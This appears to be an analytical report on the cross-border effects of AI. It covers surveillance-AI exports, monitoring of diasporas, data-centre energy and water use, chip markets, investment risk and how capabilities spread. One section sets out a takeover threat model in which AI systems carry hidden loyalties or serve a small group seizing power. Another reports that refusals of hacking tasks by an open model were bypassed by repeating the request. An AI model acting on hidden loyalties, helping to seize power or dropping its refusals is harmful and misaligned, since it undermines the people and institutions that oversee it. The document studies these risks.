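A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of weather that favors protest on the number of protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose because well-run or technically minded local governments had fewer protests.

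Police could not control the weather, but they chose how much AI to buy, so prefectures with a lot of it may have differed in ways the researchers missed. The main estimate is also imprecise, and its simplest version is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The results support the conclusion that facial recognition gave police some additional control over protest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

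### From police contract to export

The contracts also helped the suppliers. In the two years after winning its first public-security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of these were for commercial customers. The contracts brought in money and often gave firms access to government data, such as video from street cameras. A firm can train a police system on this video and then use what it learned to build a product for shops.

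Some of the firms later sold abroad. Beraja and colleagues compared them with firms whose first contract, in places with similar levels of unrest, came from a public body outside the security services. The firms with police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. That difference is large in relative terms, but only about 1 per cent of firms with police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the great majority of these contracts led to no foreign sales.

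A domestic programme can make surveillance cheaper for foreign governments. Suppose a system costs $20 million to develop and $2 million to install. A company recovering the full cost from two foreign customers would charge each at least $12 million. If its own country's police have already paid for the development, it can make a profit at any price above $2 million. Economists call this a home-market effect, in which strong demand at home for a product can turn a country into an exporter of it.

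### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 deals for such products between 2008 and 2021, involving suppliers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China made 250 of these deals (15 per cent) and the United States 215 (13 per cent). The data come from company announcements and news reports, and include sales to private buyers as well as governments. Only about 5 per cent of the deals have a known value, so the counts are a poor guide to how much money or equipment changed hands.

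The averages below cover the 100 largest economies.

| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Chinese suppliers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| American suppliers | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many purchases of surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, perhaps because they are richer. But after accounting for the buyer's income and distance, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. This pattern did not appear in China's sales of other advanced technologies or in American sales of surveillance AI, and Chinese aid to the buyers did not explain it.

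In autocracies and weak democracies, an increase of one standard deviation in unrest went with a rise of 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of buying from China in the same year. The researchers found no similar increase just before the unrest or in the two years after it. They also found none in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. The lower estimate is only marginally significant, but the pattern is hard to explain if these governments mainly wanted the systems to manage traffic or fight ordinary crime.

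The effects of the systems after they arrived are less clear. Election quality declined more in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues say that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, so the effect of the AI would be hard to isolate. Of the 21 countries that bought the most AI at such times, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive.

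### Responsibility for a foreign government's purchase

Selling surveillance technology abroad can harm people who had no say in the sale, as in Uganda. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes an article by the journalist Stephen Kafeero on how the Ugandan government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to suppress dissent after protests. The government was also exploring links between the system and its tax and immigration records. Local organizations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

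The Ugandan government chose to buy the system and to use it in this way, so it bears the main responsibility and has little reason to complain to China. The protesters do have reason to complain, because they never agreed to the purchase. Exports of this kind are agreed between governments, without the consent of the people under surveillance.

A supplier's share of the responsibility depends on what it knew and did. A company that sells standard cameras to a traffic department has contributed less to repression than one whose staff help the police find an opposition politician. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had given this kind of help in Uganda and Zambia, which Huawei denied. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should look for such harms in advance and try to prevent them. A government that knowingly helps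 another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for its help under the law of state responsibility, but this rule is harder to apply to a government that merely allowed a private sale.

Suppliers often answer that the customer would have gone elsewhere. This is often plausible, since 36 countries have exporters, and it means that one company's refusal may protect few people. But the company that makes the sale still shares responsibility for what follows, just as a getaway driver does even if another driver was available. The argument is better seen as a reason for exporting countries to act together. Beraja and colleagues suggest modelling rules for surveillance AI on existing controls over goods with both civilian and military uses.

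Few rules restrict exports of surveillance technology. Of the 23 American companies in the export data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced policies restricting such sales. The European Union can require a licence for exports of surveillance technology that might serve internal repression. Its AI Act bans certain practices within the EU, such as some forms of social scoring, but does not stop European companies from exporting systems designed for those practices.

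Responsibility is spread more widely when the export is a general-purpose input. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes how governments that want control over their own AI still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and money. Thailand's science agency, for example, announced funding from a subsidiary of the American chipmaker Nvidia to develop a Thai language model. Thai law heavily restricts criticism of the monarchy, and the model will probably reflect those restrictions. An investor in such a model knows less about how people will use it than the seller of a police system does, and the same model may also help children with homework. The article nevertheless calls on companies to check for likely abuses before working with repressive governments.

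### Surveillance of exiles and diasporas

Some states also watch their critics abroad. They can read what an exile in Toronto posts, identify her in footage of a protest and question her parents at home, though they usually can't arrest her. AI lets them do this reading with far fewer officials. Suppose a diaspora writes 200,000 relevant posts a day and one official can read 1,000. Reading everything would take 200 officials, but if software translates the posts and selects the most relevant 1 per cent, two can read the selection.

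OpenAI's threat reports contain some evidence of such projects. In February 2025 the company said it had banned ChatGPT accounts used to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not verify this. The tool appeared to run on another company's model. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help drafting a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, with police records.

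OpenAI's February 2026 report described harassment as well as monitoring. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement kept notes in ChatGPT on a campaign against critics abroad. According to these notes, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law, and forged American court documents to try to get a critic's social media account closed. OpenAI matched some of the notes to real online activity, including false reports of a dissident's death.

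These cases are good evidence that people working for or selling to the Chinese state want to use AI against critics abroad, but weaker evidence of how much AI helps them. Users mostly asked ChatGPT to edit documents and code, and OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. Older methods also work well. In 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that hackers had sent exiled Uyghur leaders a Uyghur-language text editor containing ordinary spyware.

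China is one of many countries that repress people abroad. Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, counted 1,219 physical incidents of such repression by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including assaults, detentions and unlawful deportations. The count excludes online threats and surveillance, which are probably far more common.

A surveillance system may cover far fewer exiles than residents. If it covers 10 million people at home and 10,000 abroad, only about 0.1 per cent of them are abroad. But those 10,000 people live under another country's laws, and that country has its own grounds to object when foreign officials threaten people on its territory. The host country can prosecute agents who operate there, but it can do little about an official who sends threats from Beijing.

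This surveillance also weakens the case for letting a country decide how to treat its residents. For Mill, that case depended on residents being free to leave, and a person who leaves but must stay silent to protect relatives at home has only part of that freedom.

### AI and the seizure of state power

AI might also change who controls the state. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or a single person, seize power, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try. Their argument is about future systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

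The argument starts from the fact that rulers need other people. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators today depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or leak a plan. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need so many people's cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could go wrong:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
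- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that other people trust, and inspectors might fail to detect it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that matter for seizing power.

Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, which is some evidence that AI reduces a government's need for staff. But those forces still needed officers to make arrests, and a coup requires many people to obey or stand aside. It is uncertain how far AI could replace these people. Rival officials might also have powerful AI systems, and a group that relied on AI for a coup would have to trust it to work the first time.

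The first victims would be the country's own residents, who would lose the ability to remove their rulers. What happened abroad would depend on what the new rulers did. They might attack a neighbour, or they might be too busy holding on to power at home. Any estimate of the effect abroad should count only the harm that the coup adds:

extra expected harm abroad = p × (H_coup − H_no coup)

Here p is the probability of a coup, and the two H terms are the expected harm abroad with and without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a war from 2 to 10 per cent. If the war would cost other countries $500 billion, a coup would add $40 billion of expected harm, so the 1 per cent risk of a coup adds $400 million. This added harm could be far higher for a state with nuclear weapons, and close to zero for a small state that cannot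 attack other countries.

AI systems with hidden loyalties can affect other countries more directly. A country that bought AI for its army or ministries from abroad might be unable to tell whether the systems would obey someone in the supplier's country. A decision there to build in such a loyalty would threaten the buyer's government.

### Harm across the border and rights within it

The complaints of outsiders discussed so far rest on harm that reaches them or that their own country helped to cause. Human rights give them a separate ground for concern. A government might use software developed at home to find and detain members of a religious minority, without selling the software to anyone or targeting emigrants. All the harm would stay within the country, but the detentions would be just as wrong as if some of the victims lived across the border. A government could answer complaints about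 spillover by ending its exports and its threats to exiles, but it would have to release the detainees to answer this one.

States have also accepted limits on what they may do at home. Thailand is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its restrictions on expression violate that treaty, according to Just Security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so the treaty has less legal force there. But China is a party to the international convention against racial discrimination, which is relevant to systems that single out Uyghurs.

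Governments that reject outside criticism often appeal to the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". But at a 1993 world conference in Vienna, 171 states agreed that protecting human rights is a legitimate concern of the international community. On that view, a government cannot exempt a surveillance or policing system from outside criticism by calling it a domestic matter.

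Another objection is that powerful states apply these standards selectively. In October 2019, during a trade war with China, the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese organizations, including the facial-recognition firms Megvii and SenseTime, citing abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In 2025 it announced a large AI infrastructure project with the United Arab Emirates, whose government has a long record of spying on human rights defenders, as Just Security notes. This inconsistency is a good reason to question American motives, but not a reason to doubt that the abuses in China took place.

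Outsiders who have grounds to object must still justify the particular action they take. Criticism requires little justification, and a country may usually decline to sell a product that it expects the buyer to misuse. Broad sanctions need a much stronger case, since they can impoverish the people they are meant to help. Outside support matters more when victims cannot get help at home. The Dutch parents eventually got a parliamentary inquiry and compensation, and the Dutch parliament asked the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, to examine what had gone wrong. Ugandans who asked for a ban on facial recognition were much less likely to get their government to listen, so they needed support from abroad more.

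## Electricity, water, chips and investment

Developers train and run large AI models in data centres, buildings full of computers that need electricity, cooling, chips and a lot of money. Some of a data centre's effects may reach only its neighbours, such as the noise from its fans, while others reach every country, such as the warming caused by carbon dioxide from the power station that supplies it.

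The examples below use an invented data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year, which comes to 876 gigawatt-hours (100 megawatts × 8,760 hours).

### Water and noise

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which many centres remove by evaporating water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, while using 176 terawatt-hours of electricity. At that rate, a 100-megawatt centre would consume about 330 million litres a year, roughly what 3,000 Americans use at home. This can leave less water for farms and households in a dry region, though it may matter little in a wet one.

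Operators can save water by circulating it in a closed loop and cooling it with chillers, but chillers usually need more electricity. A town that requires such a system may therefore protect its own reservoir but slightly increase carbon dioxide emissions, which do most of their damage in other countries.

Some water supplies cross borders. SpaceX plans a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, on the southern tip of Texas, and local activists say such projects in the Rio Grande Valley will "use up water", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The valley gets most of its water from the Rio Grande, which the United States shares with Mexico. A 1944 treaty divides the river, so if both countries keep to it, extra use in Texas should come out of the American share.

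### Electricity bills in Texas

Data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and delivers 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. Data centres then add 2 TWh of demand. If the grid has spare capacity, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 TWh, and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the data centres need another $400 million a year of lines and power plants, and all customers share that cost, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

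The International Energy Agency (IEA) has found no consistent link between data-centre capacity and electricity prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Large increases can still occur in particular places. The independent monitor of PJM, a grid operator serving 13 American states, attributed to data centres $9.3 billion, or 63 per cent, of one year's costs for keeping power plants available.

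Texas has dealt with these costs by itself. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had completed an audit. Each project had to disclose its owners, tax breaks, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise, light and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). Regulators had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use and received only 28 replies, as Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*.

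Requests to connect to the Texas grid came to 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of them from data centres. The grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built. When the grid operator, ERCOT, sorted the requests in September, it put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

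Democrats and Republicans both fought local projects. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. By then 93 per cent of the 465 projects ERCOT had contacted had answered its questions about community impacts, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The state resumed issuing environmental permits on 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

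Texas could act alone because its government controls who connects to its main grid, which has only small links to neighbouring grids. The people facing higher bills could vote the governor out. No foreigner had a claim to a data centre in Texas, so the pause wronged nobody abroad. But some developers may now build elsewhere, which would move the noise, water use and grid costs to those places.

### A grid shared between two countries

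Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom, has shared a single wholesale electricity market with the Republic of Ireland since 2007. Data centres used 22 per cent of the Republic's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, according to the Republic's Central Statistics Office. When demand in Dublin forces a more expensive gas plant to start up, the wholesale price can rise in Belfast too.

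Customers in Belfast can't vote for the Irish government, and Northern Ireland could avoid the shared price only by leaving the market, which would mean giving up cheaper power and backup at other times. Northern Ireland has some say because regulators from both sides oversee the market through a joint committee, but the Republic's regulator sets the rules for connecting data centres in the Republic. It is hard to tell how much these centres have added to Northern Irish bills, because the price of imported gas strongly affects the wholesale price.

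Similar effects are possible across much of Europe. Planned data-centre capacity in Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand their grids can now support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), and both countries trade power with their neighbours. In December 2024, when calm weather left Germany short of wind power, electricity prices in southern Norway reached their highest level since 2009. This shows how a shortage in one country can raise bills in another, although data centres did not cause that increase.

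A blackout is a physical harm, unlike a rise in electricity prices, which is a pecuniary externality. An AI data centre's servers can repeatedly change their power draw by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These swings can disturb the supply to other customers on the same grid, including those in other countries, unless batteries or other equipment absorb them.

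### Carbon dioxide

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. They used 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's projection for 2030 has risen from 945 TWh in its 2025 report to 950 TWh in its next one and 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, video and bank payments. The IEA expects AI-focused centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030 and to account for about three quarters of the total growth. Three quarters of the increase from 485 to 950 TWh is about 350 TWh. If that represents a tripling, AI-focused centres used about 175 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the total. This estimate is rough because the two statements come from different IEA publications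 and some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

To convert electricity into carbon dioxide, one multiplies it by the emissions per kilowatt-hour. The IEA put the world average at about 0.445 kilograms in 2024:

485 billion kWh × 0.445 kg = 216 million tonnes

The IEA's own projection that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035 suggests a lower figure of about 175 million tonnes now, or 0.36 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Many data centres are in the United States and Europe, where electricity is cleaner than the world average, which probably explains much of the difference. Either total is about 0.5 per cent of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and AI is responsible for only part of it.

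The IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise 70 per cent by 2030, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. If electricity use doubles over the same period, emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15 per cent, but they will differ a lot between countries. In 2030, coal will supply about half the electricity for AI data centres in China, gas about 60 per cent in the United States, and renewables nearly 70 per cent in the European Union. A coal plant emits roughly 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.4, so coal alone would add about 0.5 kilograms to the average kilowatt-hour in China, and gas alone would add about 0.24 in the United States.

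Most of the damage from these emissions falls abroad, whichever country produces them. Katharine Ricke and colleagues estimated in 2018 that one more tonne of carbon dioxide would cause $417 of damage worldwide, including $48 in the United States and $86 in India. On those central estimates, 88 per cent of the damage from an American tonne falls on other countries. At 0.36 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the 100-megawatt data centre would emit about 315,000 tonnes a year and cause about $130 million of damage, $116 million of it abroad. These dollar figures are very uncertain. The range for the United States alone was $1 to $118 a tonne.

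Warming from AI's electricity use harms people directly, as when drought destroys a farmer's crop, rather than through prices. No government can keep the warming out of its territory, but the source country can require cleaner power. Other countries therefore have strong grounds to object, though these are the same grounds they have for objecting to emissions from steelworks or cars. A limit on each country's total emissions would meet the objection without giving outsiders any say over AI in particular.

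### Whether AI's savings could offset its emissions

Defenders of data centres reply that AI can save more energy than it uses. Software can schedule factory machines, adjust heating and find faults in a power grid before they cause losses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. Thirteen exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, more than three times what all data centres are likely to use in 2030.

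The reply makes more sense for carbon than for water, because a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in India cancels a tonne emitted in Virginia. But the savings depend on people adopting the software. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Limited access to data is another, since only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption falls under policies that make electricity data open. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the growth of AI infrastructure and the slower reforms needed to support it.

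AI may also increase energy use outside data centres by making economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, about the same as the possible saving. AI could therefore raise or lower net emissions, depending mainly on how countries produce their energy.

It is also unclear which kinds of AI produce the savings. A program that adjusts a building's heating can be tiny compared with a frontier model. If small, specialized programs produce most of the savings, countries could have those savings without most of the new data centres. The reply is strongest for the large models that help people design or run these systems, but nobody has shown that such uses account for much of the computing.

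### Memory chips

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, memory chips stacked close to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. The American manufacturer Micron says a given amount of this memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory. If a factory that could make 100 units of ordinary memory switches 30 per cent of its silicon to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 10 units for AI and 70 for other uses.

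Micron and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the world's memory chips, so a shortage affects buyers everywhere. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise 55 to 60 per cent in a single quarter. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

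Poorer buyers are likely to notice higher memory prices most. Suppose memory makes up $15 of the cost of a $100 phone and $60 of the cost of a $1,000 phone. If the price of memory doubles and phone makers pass on the increase, the price of the cheap phone rises by 15 per cent and that of the expensive one by 6 per cent.

Buyers abroad must also pay the higher price for chips. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches them through market prices, unlike export controls, which governments use to deny chips to particular countries. High prices encourage companies to build more factories, so the harm to buyers should shrink as new factories open.

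### Minerals and electronic waste

Data centres also need copper for wiring, gallium for power electronics and small amounts of many other metals. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres in 2030 would need about 2 per cent as much copper and 11 per cent as much gallium as the whole world was using at the time of the estimate. China produces nearly all the world's gallium.

Higher demand affects a mine through prices, but the resulting harm can be physical. At Rubaya, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, miners dig the ore of tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. An armed group, M23, has controlled the site since 2024 and taxes the trade. A collapse there in January 2026 killed more than 200 people. Phones, cars and many other products use tantalum too, so no one can say how much of this mining AI caused. M23 and the traders who knowingly buy from the mine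 are also much more directly responsible for the harm than a country that hosts data centres.

Old servers become electronic waste, which can release lead and other toxic substances when people burn it or take it apart without protection. In 2024 Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. The world produced 62 million tonnes in 2022, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor*, so even the higher estimate is less than 1 per cent of what the world would produce in a decade at that rate.

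Some of this waste goes abroad. The *Monitor* estimates that about 3.3 million tonnes went from rich countries to poorer ones in 2022 through undocumented shipments. Since 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, has required exporters to get the receiving country's consent for all electronic waste. Governments therefore have a right to refuse shipments, but smugglers ignore the requirement and the United States has never ratified the treaty. When a government does consent, the rule does little to protect the workers who breathe the smoke.

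### If AI investment falls

Money for data centres crosses borders as easily as chips do. Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas, according to the IEA, and the build-out costs more than companies can fund from their own balance sheets. Shareholders and lenders in many countries therefore stand to lose money if the expected profits don't arrive.

Suppose AI companies' revenue disappoints investors. Their share prices fall, and a Dutch pension fund that owns the shares becomes poorer. The companies cancel orders, so chip manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea lose some income. If a developer can't repay its loans, its lenders may cut credit to other borrowers, including businesses unrelated to AI. American households that owned shares also spend less, including on imports.

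In *The Economist* in October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated that a fall in American shares as large as the one after the dot-com boom would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. Foreign investors would bear about 43 per cent of these losses. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that if AI shares fell moderately and borrowing became harder, world growth would fall by 0.4 percentage points. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that AI companies' growing use of debt could spread losses to lenders if share prices fell.

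Others doubt that a fall would cause a wider crisis. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, said in October 2025 that the boom might end badly but was unlikely to bring down the financial system, because companies were mostly paying for it with cash rather than debt. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that the leading companies had real earnings, unlike many dot-com firms. Demand is also growing, and major model providers reported five times as much revenue as a year earlier, according to the IEA's 2026 report. Investors can evidently give up on one part of the industry without abandoning all of it. By the time of the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, one fund holding AI infrastructure companies had lost over 43 per cent of its value since January, while another holding data-centre companies had gained over 9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable.

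Gourinchas's point about debt has weakened as companies have turned to outside funding. The argument from earnings is stronger, but it applies more to the large companies than to the smaller ones that borrow to build data centres for them. A fall in AI investment could plausibly cause a recession in some countries without causing a banking crisis.

These losses work through prices. A foreign shareholder who bought into the boom accepted that risk, but a shopkeeper whose bank stops lending after losing money on data centres did not. Greenwald and Stiglitz's work is relevant here because banks have imperfect information about borrowers, and a sudden loss of credit can close businesses that would otherwise have survived. Regulators in the shopkeeper's country can provide some protection by limiting how much its banks lend to AI companies and making them hold more capital against losses. They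 have less control over a fall in demand from the United States, which would reduce their country's exports even if none of its banks had lent to a data centre.

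## How AI capabilities spread to other countries

An AI model's abilities can spread to other countries, even though the data centre that houses it stays where it is. Suppose a developer in one country trains a model that can find flaws in software. People elsewhere can get the same ability by reading the research, hiring the researchers, downloading or stealing the weights, or training their own model on the first model's answers. They can also wait until training such a model costs less.

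### Published research and staff who move

A research paper describes a method but doesn't provide a working model, so readers still need chips, data and time to build one. Readers also learn that the method works, which makes the expense of copying it easier to justify. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power.

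Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. The founders of the French developer Mistral, for example, had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. A country can't recall a published paper or make former employees forget what they know, though it can punish people who take confidential files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

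The leading companies can also learn from the papers of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and attract people with higher salaries. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

### Released and stolen weights

A model's weights contain all of its abilities, so anyone who gets the weights can use the model almost at once. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running a model that size takes a server with several AI chips, but people in many countries can rent one.

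A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer can then no longer monitor use or ban anyone, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Repeating a request may also be enough. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

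Stolen model weights work as well as openly released ones, but they spread no further unless the thief shares them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. There is little public evidence of foreign states stealing frontier weights, but a state that succeeded would have little reason to disclose it.

Someone who breaks into an account on a closed service gets much less, because the developer can close the account. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was investigating claims of unauthorized access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

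### Distillation

A company that wants to distil a rival's model gets access directly or through a reseller, then sends the model many prompts about one skill, such as debugging code. The company trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the rival's model to grade its own model's work, then use those grades in training.

DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones and published the results. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. According to an Epoch AI essay, this kind of distillation can take as little as 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The essay tentatively concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold but not close it. A distilled model can do well on the tests its makers targeted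 and worse elsewhere, and it usually needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task.

The original developer can close the accounts used for distillation, but a model already trained this way keeps its abilities. In an April 2026 White House memo, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation, Axios reports. His argument is more plausible for the copier's next model than for the one it has already trained.

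### Falling training costs

Even if nobody shared, copied or stole anything, abilities would spread as training became cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled this process. Computing power, or compute, costs less as chips improve, and better algorithms reach a given performance with fewer operations. In their notation:

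performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers can achieve capabilities nobody has had before (the performance effect).

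An invented example shows both effects. Let performance be 10 × log₁₀(dollars × efficiency), and suppose a leader spends $1 billion and a follower $100 million. At an efficiency of 1, the leader scores 90 and the follower 80. When efficiency reaches 10, the follower scores 90, but the leader scores 100.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while the number of operations needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $28 million after one year and $8 million after two. The follower in the example would reach the leader's original score after about 22 months.

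Actual lags can be much shorter than falling computing requirements alone would predict. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150, though Moonshot used less than a tenth as many operations in training. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every nine months, a reduction that large would take more than two and a half years. Epoch's figure for GPT-5's training is speculative, but the difference is large enough to suggest that falling computing requirements only partly explain the short lag.

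The model also has exceptions. Followers catch up completely where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits. If an ability favours attackers, the leader's better AI system may not protect anyone, which Pilz and colleagues think could happen in biotechnology. In computer security, by contrast, defenders with a stronger system may find a flaw before attackers with a weaker one.

### How fast prices fall

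Researchers disagree about how quickly the price of using a model of a given ability falls. In 2025, Epoch estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, with a median of 50. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 5 to 10. Part of the difference may be that Epoch compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. After two years, a task that cost $100 would cost $4 if prices fell by a factor of 5 a year and 4 cents if they fell by a factor of 50.

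AISI's cyber tests produced a similarly wide range of price differences. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months later and performed about as well overall. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much as the comparable GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, at $6.12. These are advertised prices, which a company may set low to win customers.

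### Measuring the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points. The gap looks larger in points than in months, because about 8 points also separate GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and GPT-5.5 scored 158, but their plausible ranges, 148 to 159 and 155 to 166, overlap.

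AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could manage to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these attacks as a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

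AISI estimated from these results that open models lag the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. That range understates the lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the simulated attack than a seven-month-old closed model that was itself behind the frontier. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

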